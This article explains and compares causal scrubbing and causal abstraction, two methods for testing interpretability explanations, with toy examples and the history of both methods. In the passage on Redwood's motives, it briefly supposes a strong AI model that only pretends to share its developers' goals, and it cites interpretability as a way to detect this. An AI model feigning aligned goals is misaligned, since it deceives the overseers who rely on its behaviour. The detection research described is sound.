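# Causal Scrubbing and Causal Abstraction: Two Parallel Methods for Testing Explanations of Neural Networks

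## What it means to test an explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out which computations a trained neural network carries out between its input and its output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the explanations this research produces as algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify the network's low-level workings. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are two methods for testing whether such an algorithm is the right one for a given network.

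Researchers at Stanford point out in a blog post that a deep learning model is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone who has it can step through every operation in order. But a list of several billion multiplications does not tell a regulator whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Someone has to summarize the operations in a few statements about what the parts do, and those statements need testing because it is easy to get them wrong.

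### The network as a graph

Researchers usually start by representing the network as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry those values from one node to the next. A node's activation is the numbers it outputs on a given input. Changing the input changes the activations but not the graph.

Current language models are transformers, and most work on them follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. For each token, the residual stream is the sum of those starting numbers and everything the layers so far have added. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP layer passes each token's stream separately through a wide row of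 neurons and adds the result back in.

Because every component adds to the same stream, an early attention head can affect any later component directly, and the graph has an edge for each such connection. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) divides the same language models in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons.

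### Same outputs, different computation

The obvious test of an explanation, checking whether it predicts the network's outputs, can refute the explanation but cannot confirm it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the weights of a tiny network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Three neurons between the input and output compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output is a weighted sum of these neurons with weights 0, 1 and 0, so it equals the second neuron's value and the other two have no effect. If the weights are changed to 1, 0 and 1, the output is (i + j) + k, and the second neuron has no effect. The two networks give the same output for all thousand possible inputs.

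Suppose someone explains the first network by saying that it adds the first two digits, then adds the third. This explanation matches every output, but it is wrong because the network doesn't use the subtotal i + j to compute its output. The same explanation is right about the second network. Reading the activations doesn't reveal this difference either. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads information off activations, but a probe would find i + j in the first neuron of both networks. Geiger and colleagues built their example to show that a network can hold information perfectly without using it.

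Computer scientists call two programs functionally, or extensionally, equal if they give the same output on every input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) ranks this as the weakest form of sameness between algorithms, since any algorithm on a finite set of inputs has infinitely many functional equals. Cognitive scientists faced the same problem when they tried to model the mind on a computer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence, where two systems compute the same input–output function, from strong equivalence, where they also share the algorithm and the functional architecture that runs it.

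Networks that learn the same task don't always learn the same method. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the odd-or-even answer, meaning that when they replaced those units' activations with activations from another sequence, the output followed the other sequence more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

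He and colleagues also built a noisy recurrent network and a chain without loops whose outputs have identical statistics when read at a fixed delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two apart, but recording from a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

How different two computations are depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as 8 + 6 = 2 does on a twelve-hour clock) learn different algorithms, which the paper named Clock and Pizza, even when the networks are built similarly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail. I don't think these findings conflict, but they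 mean an explanation has to include the level of detail at which it is meant to hold.

### Faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the network actually performs. A plausible explanation, one that convinces people, may not be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be the worst outcome. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "faithfulness" to mean how well a hypothesis matches the "real reasons" behind the model's behaviour.

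Nobody can directly measure how faithful an explanation is. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations that include written rationales, researchers judge faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Explanations of a network's internals are somewhat easier to test because researchers can read every activation, but they can't directly observe whether a short description leaves out only things that don't matter.

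### Ablation

Researchers can test whether part of a network matters by intervening on it. They run the network on an input, replace a node's activation with other values, and let the rest of the network compute from there. An intervention meant to remove whatever the node contributes on that input is called an ablation. *Causal Abstraction* compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong when the region is damaged.

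Some numbers have to take the place of the old activation, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the node's average activation over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation, as Redwood calls it, sets it to the activation that the node has on another input, picked at random.

Mean ablation and resampling are easy to confuse because both involve averaging. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation puts the average activation into the network, whereas resampling puts in real activations one at a time and averages their effects.

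The two adding networks illustrate all three. Both networks receive the input (1, 2, 3), which gives the first neuron the value 3, and we overwrite only that neuron. The neuron's average over the thousand possible inputs is 9, and its value on the input (2, 5, 6) is 7.

| Replacement for the first neuron | New value | Output with weights 0, 1, 0 | Output with weights 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 6 |
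| Zero | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Activation on (2, 5, 6) | 7 | 6 | 10 |

A single overwrite distinguishes two networks that would look identical after a thousand correct sums. The last row also fits the explanation that the second network adds the first two digits and then the third. In that case, a subtotal of 7 should lead to 7 + 3, and the output is 10.

In real networks, researchers usually ablate either the parts an explanation counts as important, to check that performance drops, or the parts it counts as unimportant, to check that performance doesn't drop. Redwood Research cites work by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum that did both on a network trained for modular addition. Nanda and Lieberum believed the network relied on certain key frequencies in its internal representation of the numbers. Setting those frequencies to zero greatly increased the network's loss (a measure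 of how wrong its predictions are), while setting other, randomly chosen frequencies to zero had no effect.

This shows that the key frequencies matter, but not what they do. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work, that ablations generally suit claims about which components are important, but not claims about what information each one processes.

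Li and Subramani's results show how wide that gap can be. For each of six tasks, they identified a circuit, a small set of components responsible for the behaviour, and ablated it by setting its activations to zero. With attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. For most tasks, the components clearly mattered more than random components of the same kind and number, but they mattered to nearly everything the model did. Without the comparison across tasks, someone could easily have credited them with a specialised role.

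### A toy network and its hypothesis

To test a claim about what the parts of a network do, one must first write it down precisely. Both methods start from a hypothesis that consists of a small program a person can read, called the high-level model, and a map between the program's variables and parts of the network. The Stanford researchers call this map an alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment, and Redwood calls it a correspondence.

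Redwood Research's own example is small enough to work through by hand. A network takes in three numbers. They feed into three nodes, A, B and C, and the activations of these nodes feed into a fourth node, D, which gives the output. Each input comes with a label, true or false, and the network predicts the labels with low loss. The hypothesis about how it does so runs as follows:

- A represents "the first number is greater than 3".
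- B represents "the second number is greater than 3".
- D represents "A or B", so it is true when at least one of the two checks comes out true.
- C and the third number do not matter.

On the input (5, 6, 7), both checks are true, and so is D. On (8, 0, 4), the first check is true and the second is false, and D is still true. On (1, 2, 9), both checks and D are false, however large the third number is.

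Much of this hypothesis is about what doesn't affect the network's behaviour. The network has connections from the second and third numbers into A, from the first and third into B, and from C into D, but the hypothesis implies that nothing travelling along them makes a difference. Only which side of 3 the first number falls on should matter, not its exact size, so a 5 and an 8 in first place should have the same effect. The hypothesis doesn't specify which numbers A uses to encode a yes or a no. It describes the network's behaviour rather than the correct answers, so if some labels break the "A or B" rule, it implies that the network gets those inputs wrong.

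A network can give the same outputs on every input even if the hypothesis is false for it. Suppose A holds the larger of the first two numbers, B does nothing, and D checks whether the value in A is greater than 3. The outputs match because the larger of two numbers is greater than 3 exactly when at least one of them is. But on (1, 6, 2), A stands for "no" under the hypothesis, while in this network A holds 6, which makes D true. A good test should reject the hypothesis for this network and accept it for one that runs the two checks separately.

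Two groups working separately devised such a test between 2020 and 2022. At Stanford, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their colleagues based theirs on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. At Redwood Research, Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and six co-authors developed causal scrubbing, which uses a hypothesis to identify activations that one should be able to resample without affecting behaviour. Both methods replace activations with activations from other inputs and check whether the output is what the hypothesis implies. The question is whether two such similar tests accept and reject the same explanations, and what we can learn about communication between AI safety organisations and academia from the fact that the second group didn't start from the first group's test.

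## Two separate origins, 2020 to 2022

### A theory about causal models in general

The Stanford test grew out of work on causal models that had no special connection to neural networks. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes it from its causes. To intervene on a variable, one ignores its equation and sets its value directly. People can usually model the same thing with many variables or with few, and the theory of causal abstraction defines when the smaller model correctly summarises the larger one.

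Suppose one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. A detailed model includes both kinds, while a simpler model includes only their total. If the two kinds rise and fall together in the population, the simpler model may predict heart disease quite well. But a drug that raises the total by 20 points could do so through either kind, with opposite effects on the heart, and the simpler model gives the same prediction for both. The simpler model counts as an abstraction of the detailed one only if intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening on the simpler model.

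The Stanford group takes this theory from a few papers. In 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona wrote about causal systems with several levels. In 2017, Paul Rubenstein and six colleagues wrote about when two causal models are consistent with each other. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published "Abstracting causal models", and then, with Eberhardt, a paper on abstractions that hold only approximately.

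Geiger and his colleagues treated a trained network as the detailed model and a hypothesised program as the simple one. Networks suit the theory unusually well because anyone who has the weights can set an activation to an exact value and leave the rest of the network alone, which nobody can do with one kind of cholesterol in a body.

### Stanford: from language to a general method

The group included the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard, and its first case was natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If Kim owns a poodle, then Kim owns a dog. Negation reverses the direction of the inference. If Kim doesn't own a dog, then Kim doesn't own a poodle, but not the other way round. A person could solve such examples by first working out how "poodle" relates to "dog" and then checking for a negation. These two steps also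 serve as a hypothesis about what a network might compute on the way to its answer.

Geiger and Potts had already published a paper in 2019, with Ignacio Cases and Lauri Karttunen, on how to set fair generalisation tests for this task. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, which they wrote with Kyle Richardson, followed in April 2020. They presented it at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks that process language. According to the Stanford group's later account, the paper used an early version of causal abstraction analysis to try to explain why transformers coped so well with new combinations of words and negations.

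A year later, Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts published the theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the paper with the two adding networks, at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They built on Beckers and Halpern's definitions and moved on to harder inference examples with quantifiers (words like "every" and "some") and modifiers. Stanford also lists a 2021 paper by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, from outside the group, who used the method to look for representations of meaning inside language models.

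The researchers had trouble deciding which hypotheses to test. A variable in the high-level model could correspond to a whole layer, a few neurons or any other set of parts, so the number of possible alignments was enormous. They used probes and estimates of each neuron's contribution to the output to guess which alignments were worth trying.

The group's third step, interchange intervention training, avoids the search by choosing the alignment in advance and training the network to fit it. For example, to train a network to add three numbers and store the sum of the first two in a particular neuron, researchers run it on (1, 3, 5) but set that neuron to the activation it has on (4, 5, 6). If the neuron held the subtotal, the output would be 9 + 5 = 14, so they train the network to output 14. Geiger and seven co-authors published this method in 2022 at ICML, another large machine learning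 conference, with applications to computer vision and to language that refers to things in a scene.

In the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues added the new training objective to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The resulting language models beat ordinarily distilled ones on several standard measures. The group also used the objective to build models that explain the predictions of other models. Existing methods had mostly failed to beat simple baselines on CEBaB, a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, and Stanford reports state-of-the-art results for the new models.

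By late 2022 the Stanford work included both checking networks and building them. The researchers wanted people who rely on AI systems to be able to use the simple model to work out whether the network is robust, fair and safe to deploy.

### Redwood: from explaining small networks to testing explanations

Redwood's interpretability team came to the problem while trying to explain particular networks as completely as possible. At the time it mostly studied networks trained on tasks that a simple algorithm can solve. One was a small transformer that judged whether a string of up to 40 parentheses was balanced. The team worked out by hand what each part seemed to do, and Chan and colleagues describe the result as a qualitative explanation that still made falsifiable predictions. The team had no standard way to check those predictions.

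They thought the rest of the field lacked one too. Their examples are two well-known papers from 2022. In one, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, stores facts. To check their answer, they altered activations at the location they had found, and the model then behaved as though a different fact were true. In the other, Anthropic researchers studied induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A", and offered six lines of evidence for what these heads do. Chan and colleagues call such methods ad hoc. A reader has to understand both the explanation and the thing it explains, then judge each result for themselves.

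Redwood Research acknowledges a strong influence from a study of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects, which Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien worked on. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent an email to", the model should continue with "Anna". Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible, and they defined what the circuit does on its own by mean-ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with their averages. They could then require a good circuit to preserve the behaviour and to include any spare components that do a similar job. Redwood's team describes causal scrubbing as a generalised form of this "ablate, then measure" approach that uses activations from other inputs instead of averages.

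The other acknowledged influence was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation where Paul Christiano and Mark Xu were working on "heuristic" explanations of neural networks. Number theorists often use heuristic arguments. For example, they can't prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they can estimate how many such pairs lie below a given number by treating primes as if they fell at random with a known density. The estimate stands until someone finds a pattern it leaves out. Chan and colleagues credit ARC with a link to a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on a probabilistic argument of this kind for the abc conjecture.

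Causal scrubbing applies the idea to networks. The tester treats everything in the network as unrelated except for the relationships that the hypothesis names, and measures how well the network still performs. This also makes a good result less conclusive than a mathematical proof. No later argument can overturn a proof, but Redwood Research expects that people working on interpretability will have to accept "arguments that might be overturned by future arguments".

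Redwood first put a draft of the work on its website. The draft includes a call to apply to a Redwood research programme by November 8th, so it was public by early November 2022. The final version appeared in December as four posts on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. Chan and Garriga-Alonso's six co-authors were Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas, Ryan Greenblatt, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Ansh Radhakrishnan and Jenny Nitishinskaya. The team thanks Tao Lin for writing the software and Kshitij Sachan for his part in early versions of the method.

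### What Redwood wanted the test for

The Redwood researchers say they were looking for the interpretability equivalent of property-based testing. In ordinary software testing, a programmer writes down particular inputs and their expected outputs. In property-based testing, the programmer states a general rule, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original list", and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. In Redwood's version, the hypothesis takes the place of the rule and the algorithm derives the activation swaps from it, so nobody has to design an experiment for each new explanation.

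Much of the appeal of a mechanical test was that it would make it easier to study larger models and subtler effects with bigger teams. Redwood Research thought this could matter a great deal if there were a rush of interpretability work just before the deployment of transformative AI. Chan and colleagues compare this to other sciences, where simple statistics are enough to study large effects but small effects need more careful methods. They also hoped for a procedure that would reach correct conclusions even if the people or programs proposing the hypotheses were not trustworthy. They compare this to type systems in programming, which catch certain errors in a large codebase no matter who wrote the code.

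Once a program can score hypotheses, another program can search for ones that score well. The team had already done some of this and hoped to do much more. They also suggested training AI models to write explanations that score well and that people can understand.

Redwood Research thought that most of what happens inside a powerful AI system might be too complex for any person to understand, or that understandable explanations might exist but nobody could find them in practice. It says that a lot of its interest in causal scrubbing comes from uses that would still work in either case, because nobody would need to read the explanations. One of these involves a weak model that people trust and a strong model that they don't. A search could produce explanations of why the two models take similar actions, and a difference in the structure of these explanations might reveal that the strong model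 is only pretending to share its developers' goals. Another is relaxed adversarial training, which tries to correct bad behaviour that random testing would almost never trigger. This requires a way to judge arguments about what a model's internals imply, and a program could do the judging. ARC also hoped to use objects like causal scrubbing hypotheses during training, as part of a strategy for getting models to reveal what they know.

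The Stanford group thought of an explanation as something a person can use to answer questions about a model, and none of these uses fits that idea. Both groups were concerned with safety, and one of the three questions that open the Stanford researchers' blog post is "Is it safe to deploy?" But the Stanford group valued explanations mainly because people can understand them, while Redwood would have settled for explanations that a computer could check.

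### The evidence that Redwood worked independently

The Stanford papers of 2020, 2021 and 2022 all came out before Redwood had published anything on causal scrubbing, so Redwood could in principle have borrowed from Stanford, but not the other way around.

Redwood's documents suggest that it didn't build causal scrubbing on the Stanford work on causal abstraction. The main post's related work section covers ablations, causal tracing (the method Meng and colleagues used to look for facts) and ARC's heuristic explanations. It doesn't mention the Stanford papers, and neither does the long November draft, including its appendices.

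The missing citation is weak evidence that Chan and colleagues didn't know the Stanford method well, since authors leave out relevant work for all sorts of reasons. Their description of the field makes it more convincing. In the draft, they write that "there hasn't been much work" on how well an interpretation explains what it is supposed to explain, and they recommend causal scrubbing as the default test "in the absence of other alternatives". They also spend a paragraph on how their method differs from causal tracing, which uses random noise in place of real activations and doesn't test a hypothesis about the whole network. The Stanford method was much more similar to theirs and would have been the obvious comparison if they had known it well. Instead, a reader pointed out the resemblance in the comments under the post.

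The vocabulary is less clear evidence of whether the two methods arose separately. Redwood's "resampling ablation" comes from the practice of knocking out components, and "extensional equality" comes from logic and computer science, while Stanford's terms come mostly from the study of causation. But the November draft sometimes calls the swaps "interchanges", and Stanford calls its own swap an "interchange intervention". The overlap could reflect the influence of the Stanford papers or be a coincidence, since "interchange" is also an ordinary word for a swap.

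Redwood Research also had many chances to hear about Stanford's work, which had appeared at two of the largest machine learning conferences by the time of the draft. Redwood thanks eight people for comments on drafts, among them Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. Either none of these readers mentioned the Stanford papers or Redwood chose not to cite them. The documents don't show which, and they don't rule out that some of the ideas reached Redwood indirectly, through conversations or through papers whose authors had read Geiger.

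### Common ancestors

Both groups were drawing on the same earlier research, even if nobody at Redwood had heard of the Stanford work. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, dates the first signs of the current wave to 2017 and 2018. Around that time researchers began to change a network's activations and observe the effects, for instance by forcing individual neurons on or off in networks that generate images. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues made the approach much more popular with a method for scoring how much each neuron or attention head causally contributes to a language model's behaviour.

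Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable. To find the indirect effect of a component, a researcher runs the network normally and measures some feature of the output, then runs it again on the same input with the component set to another value, and takes the difference. As in ablation, the other value can be zero, an average or the component's activation on an input with a different right answer. Mueller and colleagues trace the reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causation in terms of what would have happened if the cause had been absent, and to Judea Pearl's later methods for measuring such effects.

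Overwriting activations to see what they do was already a common technique, and one standard way to do it was to take the new values from another input. Redwood and Stanford also refer to some of the same earlier research, including Meng and colleagues' work on facts in GPT-2 and the "Circuits" articles, in which researchers tried to reverse-engineer image-recognition networks neuron by neuron.

Both groups extended experiments on one component to claims about how several components work together. Mediation analysis shows how much a component matters, and the Stanford researchers describe it as the special case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain of three variables: the input, an intermediate variable, and the output. Their method allows any program in place of the chain. Redwood Research similarly says that, in its method, ablating a single module amounts to testing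 the hypothesis that the module doesn't matter.

That makes it less of a coincidence that two groups developed similar methods independently. By 2021, anyone who was unhappy with one-component experiments and wanted to test a complete account of a network had most of the necessary tools. Geiger et al. (2025) have since expressed activation patching, causal mediation analysis and causal scrubbing in the language of causal abstraction. This shows how closely the methods are related, but it was possible only in hindsight and isn't evidence that one group learned from the other.

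## The shared test: swapping activations between inputs

Both methods test a hypothesis about a network by copying activations from one run into another. Researchers must first write the hypothesis down, and the two methods use formats that look different but contain mostly the same information.

### Two ways to write down a hypothesis

Redwood Research begins with the behaviour it wants to explain, which it writes as a function f that turns every input into a number. If the question is why a network has low loss, f runs the network and then works out the loss from the label, so the label and the loss become part of the graph. The thing to explain is the average of f over a dataset. A hypothesis about it has three parts, (G, I, c):

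- G is a computational graph that gives the same output as f on every input. Researchers can rewrite the network to get a convenient G, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms or grouping several steps into one node.
- I, the interpretation, is the small program, also drawn as a graph.
- c, the correspondence, sends each node of I to a node of G.

The correspondence c has to be an injective graph homomorphism. "Injective" means that c never sends two nodes of I to the same node of G. "Homomorphism" means that wherever I has an edge, G has one between the corresponding nodes. In addition, c must send input to input and output to output.

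In the toy example, c maps the program's nodes A', B' and D' to the network's nodes A, B and D. The program's edge from A' to D' matches the network's edge from A to D. A hypothesis that B' depends on A' would fail before any experiment, because the network has no edge from A to B. But the network can have edges that the program lacks. Its edge from C to D has no match in the program, and the missing edge represents the claim that C doesn't matter.

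The Stanford format, as *Causal Abstraction* defines it, has a low-level model L (the network), a high-level model H (the program) and an alignment ⟨Π, π⟩. Π sorts the network's variables into groups, one for each variable of the program and one for the leftovers. For each variable of the program, π contains a function that maps the activations in that variable's group to a value of that variable. In the toy network, the group for A' contains only A, and its function maps each activation of A to true or false.

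| What it specifies | Redwood | Stanford | In the toy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | G | L | A, B, C, D and the inputs |
| The program | I | H | A', B', D' and the inputs they use |
| Which parts match | c | Π | A' with A, B' with B, D' with D |
| What an activation stands for | Not specified | π | Which activations of A mean "yes" |

A group in Π can contain hundreds of neurons, while c maps each variable to one node. But Redwood can merge those neurons into a single node when it writes G. Stanford doesn't list edges separately because the equations determine them. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second.

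In Redwood's format, a node that c doesn't reach is one that shouldn't matter, but a leftover variable in Stanford's format can matter a great deal. *Causal Abstraction* gives the example of a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. One neuron holds x − y if that is positive and zero otherwise, another does the same for y − x, a third holds x + y, and the output is half their total. A researcher can put the third neuron among the leftovers, and the output's equation then computes x + y directly from the inputs. So C is irrelevant in the toy hypothesis because the equation for D' uses only A' and B', not because C is a leftover.

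*Causal Abstraction* reduces every alignment to three operations: dropping variables, merging groups of variables into one, and merging values. For the toy network, a researcher drops C and the third number, has no variables to merge, and treats all the activations of A that mean "yes" as a single value. Redwood's format covers dropping and merging variables through G and c. It has no explicit step for merging activations, but the test still works because of where the replacement activations come from.

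### One swap, two names

Suppose M is a causal model with inputs, s is a source input, and X is the set of variables to overwrite. Running M on s gives every variable a value, and the researcher keeps the values of X. *Causal Abstraction* defines the interchange intervention for any number of sources, each with its own variables. The sets can't overlap or include the inputs:

IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩) = ⋃ⱼ Proj_Xⱼ(Solve(M_sⱼ))

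Here M_sⱼ is the model with its input set to sⱼ, Solve finds the value of every variable, Proj_Xⱼ keeps only the values of the variables in Xⱼ, and ⋃ⱼ combines these values across all the sources. The researcher then runs M on the base input while holding those variables at the combined values.

For example, we can overwrite A in the toy network, using (1, 2, 9) as the base input and (8, 0, 4) as the source input. On the base input, both checks fail and the output is false. If the hypothesis is right, the activation D receives from A after the swap encodes that the first number is greater than 3, and the output becomes true. The definition also applies when M is the program, where the swap changes both A' and D' from false to true. Researchers can therefore make the same swap in the network and in the program and compare the results.

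Resampling ablation is an interchange intervention with one randomly chosen source. Redwood uses the term in two situations. If the hypothesis implies that a module doesn't matter, any input can be the source. If the module corresponds to a variable of the program, the source must give that variable the same value as the base input does, so A's activation on (5, 6, 7) may replace its activation on (8, 0, 4). *Causal Abstraction* also uses the term in both ways. In its list of common ablations, the new activation simply comes from a different input, while its account of causal scrubbing applies the term to sources that agree with the base input on a variable. Its definition of an interchange intervention covers both uses.

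Redwood also makes swaps inside the source runs, so an activation copied into one run may come from a run that already contains copied activations. *Causal Abstraction* calls this a recursive interchange intervention and uses it to write out Redwood's whole procedure. Both methods use the same kind of swap, but the Stanford group also makes swaps that should change the output.

*Causal Abstraction* notes that some papers use "activation patching" to mean interchange interventions, while others also use it for zero and mean ablation, or for any change to an activation. It proposes keeping the term for the broad sense.

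### Why the replacement comes from a real input

Suppose a researcher wants to switch A from "no" to "yes". To set A directly, they would have to know which activations represent "yes", and in a real network these might form a pattern across hundreds of neurons that nobody has worked out. Instead, they can run the network on an input whose first number is greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activations on that input will represent "yes", and the researcher can copy them into the original run without understanding them.

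This is why Redwood's hypotheses don't need a counterpart to π. Redwood Research notes that c shows only which nodes correspond, not how to translate a value of the program into an activation. The Stanford researchers do have π, but they can build it automatically for everything between the input and the output. They run the network and the program on the same input and pair up the results. If A outputs 0.8 on (5, 6, 7), where A' is true, and −0.3 on (1, 2, 9), where A' is false, then 0.8 means true and −0.3 means false.

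This recipe fails if the same activation occurs with two different values. In the earlier network, where A holds the larger of the first two numbers, A is 5 on both (5, 1, 0), where A' is true, and (1, 5, 0), where A' is false, so 5 would have to mean both true and false. Under the definition in *Causal Abstraction*, the abstraction relation doesn't hold in such cases, so this hypothesis fails without any swaps. In a large network, two inputs rarely produce exactly the same activations, so researchers have to rely on swaps to find the mistake.

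Because of this shortcut, a successful test shows very little about the encoding. Redwood says that causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim than "A represents A'", namely that A and A' sort the inputs into the same groups. Redwood thinks this is enough for a meaningful test but not enough to rule out every wrong hypothesis. For example, if every first number in the dataset is either below 3 or above 6, swaps can't distinguish "greater than 3" from "greater than 5", because both descriptions permit the same swaps. The Stanford test has the same limitation if it draws its inputs from the same dataset.

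A suitable source input also has to exist. Redwood points out that text from the web probably contains only one sequence with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A researcher testing a hypothesis about how a network handles such sequences would then have no other input to take activations from.

### The case against zero and mean ablation

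Redwood prefers resampling because of how it interprets the claim that a part of a network doesn't matter for some behaviour. On its interpretation, the behaviour may depend on what the part's activations are generally like, but not on how they vary with the input. Resampling fits this claim well because the new activation is still typical for that part but has no connection to the right answer. A stronger claim, that the network never uses the part's activations, would imply that they could be replaced with enormous numbers without any effect. In practice, such a replacement would wreck almost any network, even where the part has nothing to do with the behaviour.

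Redwood has three objections to zero and mean ablation. The first is that they give the network activations it may never have produced. If a module's activations lie on a ring, for instance, their mean falls in the empty middle. Zero is a little more natural for networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, but it's rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in the circuit experiments described earlier, but they call zero arbitrary because there's no reason to expect it to be neutral. They also reran their main experiments with mean ablation.

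These ablations can also push measured performance in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules is irrelevant to the data being studied. Training never constrained what the model does when this module's activation is exactly its mean, and setting it to the mean happens to add 1 to the prediction. If the model predicts 12 and the answer is 10, mean ablation increases the error from 2 to 3, so the module looks useful. If the model predicts 8, the error falls from 2 to 1, so the module looks harmful. Resampling avoids this problem because it only uses activations that occur in the model anyway.

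Third, replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood's example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout removes M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so the model switches to M3. A researcher would conclude that M2 was doing nothing. With resampling, M2's activation is replaced with a normal-looking one from another input, the model uses it, and performance drops.

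Redwood admits that this example is somewhat unrealistic. It also doesn't show that zero ablation gives a wrong answer, since the model can manage without M2. But an explanation of how the model normally gets its answer has to include M2, and only resampling reveals this. The two kinds of ablation test different things, and someone who wants to know whether it's safe to delete part of a network may well prefer zero ablation.

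The Stanford definitions lead to a similar restriction for a different reason. Because researchers build π from real runs, it covers only activations that some input produces. The hypothesis implies nothing about the output for any other activation, so the result of inserting one can't count for or against it. For example, suppose A outputs 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the first number is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. Then A's mean is 0.2, and neither 0.2 nor 0 represents "yes" or "no".

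This problem did not appear in the two adding networks because 0 and 9 are both possible subtotals. Setting the first neuron to zero has the same effect as copying its activation from an input that begins with two zeros. In the network that uses the subtotal, all three ablations therefore gave the outputs that the explanation implies (0 + 3, 9 + 3 and 7 + 3).

*Causal Abstraction* can still describe ablations that use other values, but only with a program that includes a switch variable recording whether the part has been ablated. Such a program can show that a network uses a concept, but not how.

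### Combinations that no input produces

Redwood criticises zero and mean ablation for taking the network off distribution, into states it doesn't reach on normal inputs. Swapping in real activations solves this for each activation separately, but the combination of activations can still be off distribution.

The adding networks contain an example. On the input (1, 2, 3), the three neurons hold 3, 6 and 3. Copying the first neuron's activation from (2, 5, 6) changes this to 7, 6 and 3. No input produces that state, because the second neuron always holds the sum of the other two, and 7 + 3 is 10, not 6. The swap still gave a sensible result because the network's output doesn't depend on the second neuron.

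Suppose the network also had a part that compared the second neuron with the sum of the other two and made the output 100 whenever they differed. It would still get all thousand sums right by adding the first two digits and then the third. But any swap that changed the subtotal would produce 100, so the explanation would fail the test.

Redwood mostly avoids the swap in this example because it only replaces the subtotal with an equal subtotal, which leaves the neurons at 3, 6 and 3. But the explanation also implies that the second neuron doesn't matter, so Redwood would replace its activation with one from any other input. With (2, 5, 6) again, the neurons would hold 3, 13 and 3, and the output would be 100. Both methods would reject the explanation. That rejection is a mistake caused by the swap if an explanation only has to cover what happens on real inputs, but it is correct if the explanation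 also has to cover a safeguard that never activates on them.

The more swaps a test makes at once, the more such combinations it creates. Redwood Research's test of its most detailed hypothesis about the parentheses network combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Redwood takes all the unimportant activations that feed into a given node from the same random input, to limit the problem and to make the result depend less on how finely researchers divide the graph. Redwood thinks the inputs to its scrubbed networks should keep some of their usual correlations, but isn't sure which ones matter.

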